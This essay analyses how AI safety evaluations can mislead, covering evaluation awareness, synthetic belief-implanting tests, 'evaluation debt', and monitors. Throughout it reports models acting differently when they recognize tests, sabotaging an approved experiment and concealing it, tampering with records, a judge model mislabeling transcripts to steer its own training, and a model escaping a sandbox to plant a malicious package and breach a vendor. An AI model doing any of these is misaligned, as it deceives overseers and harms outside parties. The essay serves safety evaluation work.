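All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness weakens that assumption, and a simple extension of the rule of three shows by how much. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well when it does. The recognized tests then contain no information about how it behaves the rest of the time. If the rest are a fair sample, n clean trials bound the failure rate outside recognized tests at about

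3 / ((1 − a)n).

Recent models recognize many tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator model with access to the tested model's internal states read the audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far those states connected awareness of a test to something the model did. The score reached the threshold for such a connection in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

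If a were 43 percent, 3,000 clean trials would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 570 instead of 1 in 1,000, which is a tolerable loss. But a can be far higher. According to Digital Today, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognized its standard tests with a probability of 99.72 percent. At that level, only about eight of the 3,000 trials would count, and the true failure rate could be as high as 30 percent. Restoring the bound of 1 in 1,000 would take more than a million runs and cost about $2 million.

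This is the worst case, because a model can recognize a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Claude's constitution asks Claude to do this. The important question is how much recognition changes behavior, and the evidence is mixed.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its tests. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on other tests.

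The effect may be larger in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a honeypot where they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated about as often without the line (57 percent of runs) as with it (53 percent), while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without it and 7 percent with it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the experiment took only a couple of days and peralice chose a prompt change that had looked especially telling in earlier work. But a developer who saw only the 7 percent result would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when the line is absent.

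Recognizing a test can also make behavior worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a staged scenario as a puzzle or a test of ability. In one case, it reasoned that the solution to the puzzle was blackmail. Anthropic found something similar in an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, whose internal states sometimes indicated that it thought the environment was fake and the opportunity for an unauthorized action had been planted. It took the action anyway. Failing a staged test therefore doesn't always show how a model would treat real people, but a model that is careless whenever it thinks a situation is fake will be dangerous when it mistakes a real situation for a fake one.

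Models do not always mention when they recognize a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a simulated user spent months growing dependent on Mythos 5.1 for emotional support. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Neither side mentioned grading, but a tool that translates internal activations into words produced a description of the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". A developer who searched only the model's written reasoning would have missed most of the signs that it had recognized a test.

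Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, Transformer reported. This seems right when the model recognizes a test and nobody has measured how that recognition affects its behavior. For the same reason, cheema wants Anthropic to publish that effect as well as how often the model recognizes tests. A developer could measure the effect by running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are tests, then report the difference.

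Another option is a more realistic test, such as OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which recreates the conditions of real use as closely as possible. Digital Today reports that the method sharply reduced how often models recognized tests and that it predicted the frequency of most problems well. For one kind of reward hacking, the prediction was off by a factor of ten or more.

In its study of alignment midtraining, OpenAI suggested that training on documents about AI alignment might make models more aware of evaluations, but did not test this. The suggestion is plausible, since a model that has read thousands of stories about AIs in staged dilemmas may recognize a staged dilemma more easily. For a similar reason, Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues for removing information about specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from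 pretraining text, but acknowledges that this argument also rests mostly on intuition.

Documents could also have the opposite effect on test results if they teach the model to act the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. The model's awareness of tests would then rise while the effect of that awareness on its behavior fell. To find out whether this happens, a developer would have to measure both in two copies of a model that differ only in whether they trained on the documents.

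### Changing a belief to reveal a motive

Synthetic document finetuning can also serve as a measuring tool. Højmark and colleagues used it in this way when they gave copies of the same checkpoint opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards, then watched how often each broke a promise. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

S = (promises broken when the grader rewards task completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty).

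S was 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint of o3 and 87 − 9 = 78 points for the late one, so the late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what the grader appeared to reward.

Comparing the copies shows that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader valued, which an ordinary honeypot could not have revealed. A developer who tested the late checkpoint only while it believed the grader valued honesty would have seen the 9 percent and concluded that the model was fairly trustworthy.

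The comparison also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness. Both copies face the same scenario, so if awareness lowers the rate of broken promises by the same amount in each, it doesn't affect the difference between them. It would affect the difference if one set of documents made the model more suspicious of tests than the other did. In this case, recognizing the test is part of what the developer wants to study, since a model can try to please a grader only if it thinks there is one.

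Large differences take few runs to detect. With 100 runs per copy, the standard error of the late checkpoint's 78-point difference would be about 4 points. But ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs, even if none of them fails. The documents are cheap to produce, but the developer has to finetune two copies of each checkpoint, and outside evaluators can do this only if they have access to the weights or a finetuning service.

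A large S is good evidence that a model adjusts its behavior to suit the grader. A small S is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model ignores the grader or that it did not learn what the documents say. In the coding environments where Højmark and colleagues' models rarely recalled the implanted facts, a small difference would have been weak evidence that the models ignored the grader. The developer therefore has to check that each copy uses the belief during the task. The developer also measures S on finetuned copies, not on the model customers will use.

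Adding a line to the prompt, as peralice did, is a faster version of the same idea that needs no training. But a model might not treat a claim in its prompt as true, and in Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompted beliefs held up worse than beliefs instilled by training on documents.

### Automating the work

Much of this testing is already automated. Mythos 5 acted as an investigator and as the judge in the audit of Mythos 5.1, and reviewed the resulting report. In automated alignment research, models also design experiments, try remedies and measure the results. This could reduce the cost of staff time, which otherwise grows with every new scenario and suspicious transcript.

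The main published example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, whose title limits the claim to well-characterized failures. For these, a model can try many remedies and keep those that improve the score, but someone must first discover the failure and build a test that measures it. Automation also makes tests unreliable sooner, because a system that tries hundreds of remedies against one honeypot will eventually find some that work only on that honeypot. Automation may therefore save research effort but increase the need for held-out evaluations.

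Automated checkers also miss flaws. Before training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used older models to look for exploitable flaws in new training environments. Those models were not capable enough to find certain hacks, and Anthropic did not recheck older environments after improving the process. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these flaws when given much more computing time and better instructions, so spending more on computing can reduce the number missed.

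A judge may also favor models like itself. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was responsible. That bias is too small to change most conclusions. A shared misunderstanding of what counts as good behavior would be more serious, and comparing scores from judges in the same family would not reveal it.

People still have to resolve some disagreements between a grader and the model it grades. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots, the grader correctly flagged only a few cases of cheating, which at first looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to change what the solutions did.

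## When do the savings become a debt?

A developer who saves money on training and spends some of it on extra tests has made an ordinary trade. The saving becomes a debt when the developer skips the tests and then makes decisions as if the model had passed them.

### From technical debt to evaluation debt

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for a shortcut that saves time now but causes work later. A team in a hurry might copy a piece of code into five places instead of writing it once. The program works, but every later change to that code takes five edits, and eventually someone forgets one. The extra edits are like interest on a loan, and replacing the five copies with one is like repaying the principal.

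Tukur (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed technical debt in systems that contain AI. Unlike conventional technical debt, many of the debts in these systems stay hidden and spread through tightly connected pipelines. They can spread this way in alignment training because developers use existing models to write training documents and judge the results. An unnoticed fault in one model can affect the documents it writes, and through them the next model.

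*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The paper proposes a register of "debt cards" that connect safety claims to their evidence and to the organization's decisions. For a model trained on constitution documents, one card might record the claim that the model respects approval steps even when they slow it down, a honeypot score from the checkpoint before RL as evidence, and the decision to give the model access to customers' files. The register is also meant to track how evidence goes out of date. This score would do so soon after RL began, because later training can undo what a model learned from documents.

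Evaluation debt is narrower, because it covers only missing checks. A developer can have a good safety method and still have evaluation debt if it hasn't run the tests that would show the method worked. The rule that delay alone creates no debt comes from Celik and Al-Hashimi's account of scientific research. They also propose "decision gates" to keep such debts visible. Before a consequential decision, someone examines the claims it depends on. An accountable person must then resolve any outstanding checks or explicitly accept the risk of going ahead without them.

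They also suggest measuring the debt by the number of unchecked items, their age, their consequences and how many later steps depend on them. When a developer starts RL from an untested checkpoint, one later step depends on an unchecked item. If the finished model then writes training documents for its successor, a fault found in the first checkpoint would force the developer to re-examine the RL run, the documents and the successor.

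Graded training can create the same kind of debt. This happens when a developer takes a high reward as proof that the model will behave well in situations that never came up in training, even though nobody has checked its behavior there.

### Where the metaphor breaks down

Unlike most borrowers, who know how much they owe, a developer may not know what it would take to carry out a missing check. Sometimes a few hundred test runs would be enough. In other cases, according to the position paper on safety debt, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. For example, nobody has a dependable way to establish how a model behaves when it thinks no one is testing it, so a developer can't simply budget for that check.

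Running a missing test also differs from repaying a loan, because the test may reveal a fault that takes far more work to fix than the test took to run. A model with little evaluation debt can still be unsafe, since a developer may test it thoroughly, find serious faults and release it anyway.

Zero debt is not a sensible target either. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that trying to verify every proposition would bring research to a halt, and so would testing every checkpoint in every situation. They also warn that a recorded check can conceal a superficial examination. A register full of completed cards could therefore make a developer more confident without improving the evidence.

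### A break-even calculation

Whether indirect training saves money overall depends on how its savings compare with the costs it adds. It pays if

S > U + nC + ΔH,

where S is the saving on training, U is the cost of extra checks before training, C is the extra cost of testing each checkpoint, and n is the number of checkpoints. ΔH is the rise in expected harm from failures that the developer misses.

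Suppose, using invented figures, that indirect training saves $200,000 but requires $40,000 of extra tests per checkpoint, with no other costs. Testing five checkpoints uses up the savings, and testing a sixth leaves the developer $40,000 behind.

| Invented case | Checks before training | Extra tests per checkpoint | Rise in expected harm | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests only | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | 5 checkpoints |
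| Extra tests and a document review | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 4 checkpoints |
| The same, with more missed failures | $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 2.5 checkpoints |
| The same tests with either kind of training | $0 | $0 | $0 | Always pays |

The $60,000 in the third case is the expected harm from a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of missing a failure that would cost $60 million. If the failure would cost $600 million, the same rise would add $600,000 in expected harm, and indirect training would lose money even before counting the cost of testing checkpoints. The size of this rise can easily decide the result, but it is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody can estimate a change of 0.1 points with any confidence, because ruling out a failure rate that small takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

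Only differences between the two kinds of training count. A developer who would spend $50,000 auditing the final model in either case should leave that sum out. Indirect training creates no evaluation debt if the audit gives the same confidence either way and the developer waits for its result before relying on the model. But if graded training would have produced transcripts that reveal a fault, such as guessing passwords, a developer without those transcripts may need a larger audit. The cost of the additional sessions then belongs in C.

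Some of the terms can be negative. Graded training needs its own checks, such as searching for tasks that reward cheating, so a developer who uses less of it may spend less on those checks. If documents make a model safer in use, as Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot results suggest they might, expected harm falls. Indirect training could then be worthwhile even if it cost more than grading.

The calculation also shows why debt is tempting. A developer who has reached the sixth checkpoint can avoid a loss on paper by skipping its tests. This saves $40,000, which appears in the accounts, and raises expected harm by an unknown amount, which doesn't. Cheap training may add to the problem by encouraging developers to train more versions, though a version that nobody uses or builds on creates no debt and doesn't need full testing.

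### Who pays for what the developer misses

The calculation adds up everyone's costs, but the developer doesn't pay all of them. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that a person who produces a document with AI saves time, while judges, teachers, clients and colleagues have to check, correct or reject it. A developer who skips tests similarly leaves work to customers. If the developer saves $40,000 by skipping a check that 1,000 customers then each make for $500, the customers together spend $500,000.

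Customers would have to do some of this testing anyway. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behavior as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S is the surrounding software and prompts, and C is the context of use. (S and C here are not the savings and testing costs above.) They give the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other requires the model to ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. Tests of the weights alone can't distinguish the two systems, although one is clearly safer.

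Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. In a test with 180 transcripts, instructing the models in the prompt to give such help raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A customer who switches models therefore can't assume an existing safeguard will still work.

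A model's release can become part of the evidence that it is safe. The independent evaluator METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable because real use includes far more situations than any audit. But it covers only failures that someone noticed, and customers helped to produce it by taking the risk.

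### Failures found in simulations

Researchers still find failures in models that have passed their developers' tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies and described four kinds of failure, all in simulated workplaces: sabotaging research, helping with fraud, mislabeling data and coaching an employee to disclose confidential information.

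In the sabotage scenario, a model works as a research agent and objects to an experiment its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the contents of a file needed for the experiment with zeros, let the run finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11. Ten other models never concealed interference in 200 total runs, though 20 runs without concealment are still consistent with a true concealment rate of about 14 percent for any one model.

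In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an AI agent to tidy up the company's files, which include a record of a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Some models made the opposite mistake. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

Lynch and colleagues showed that a determined search can still find serious misbehavior after a model's release, when customers may already be relying on the model. Because they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, their results don't show which company's models are safest or how often such misbehavior happens in real offices.

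The mislabeling experiments bear most directly on evaluation debt, because many of the checks in indirect training depend on AI judges. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The judges had to answer whether Claude had complied, so the correct answer was always no. But the researchers also told the judges in the prompt that transcripts marked as noncompliant would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

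Under these conditions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of its judgments. The rate was 27.8 percent when the prompt stated no consequence, and 16.7 percent when it reversed the consequence so that a label of compliant would discourage obedience. In its reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behavior it approved of. Claude's constitution tells it not to influence training in unauthorized ways, so this is another case of a model acting against a principle its developer had tried to teach it.

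A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 percent, largely because the model then declined to label most cases. Under the original definition, an explicit option to decline also helped, but Opus 4.8 still chose the false label 16.7 percent of the time. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, but the comparison is lopsided because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, such as AI welfare and mass surveillance.

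A developer who used such a judge could record every document or transcript as checked and still have a debt. Not telling the judge what its labels are for and adding a second judge from another model family should reduce the risk, but people still need to compare a sample of the verdicts with the transcripts.

### Real incidents that testing did not predict

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's rate of misaligned behavior was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. It later found a fourth incident. In September, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines what went wrong.

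In each test, Claude had to break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 got online, registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

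Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still went ahead until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing with its task. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what it was doing.

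Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the permitted targets and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The auditor in these runs was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

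The incidents also show that a record is of little use until someone reads it. The earliest happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search had missed that set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If those averaged 20,000 tokens each, reading them at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens would cost about $1.5 million. A developer who grades behavior but never reads the transcripts can have as much checking left to do as one who trains on documents.

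Monitoring during use could have caught some of this, and Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the old transcripts. Its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers that accompany its released models would have stopped the three main incidents, but the company switches them off for cybersecurity tests. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

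Nobody has traced any of these failures, simulated or real, to indirect training. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it trains its production models on documents, example answers and graded tasks, so the incidents can't show the separate effect of each.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early RL environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found the model more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes this was a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more alignment environments lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence for keeping some direct behavioral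 supervision, whatever other training a developer uses.

### The position of outside evaluators

A developer has an interest in believing that its debts are small, so outside checks are especially important. But outside evaluators often have little time and limited access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

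Harder tests also cost more. One evaluation company told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the short deadlines and limited access arise because developers grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

Later arrangements varied widely. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took at least a week from their first problematic behavior to realize that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reported. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that, apart from the redactions they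 note explicitly, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to make this level of detail public. Anthropic's agreement with METR on Anthropic's own incidents gives METR at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

Giving evaluators more access does not always let the public see more. For METR's October review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions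 had affected the evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

People with no special access depend on system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how far outsiders can verify a card's claims. It found that several of the strongest benchmark results depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limits, and Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compare with competitors'.

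Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported a serious regression quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, in the Mythos 5 card. The card included a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier models to compromise safety research. Simula found a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A customer who read only the summary of the Mythos 5 card could have relied on the model without learning that an outside test had found a problem.
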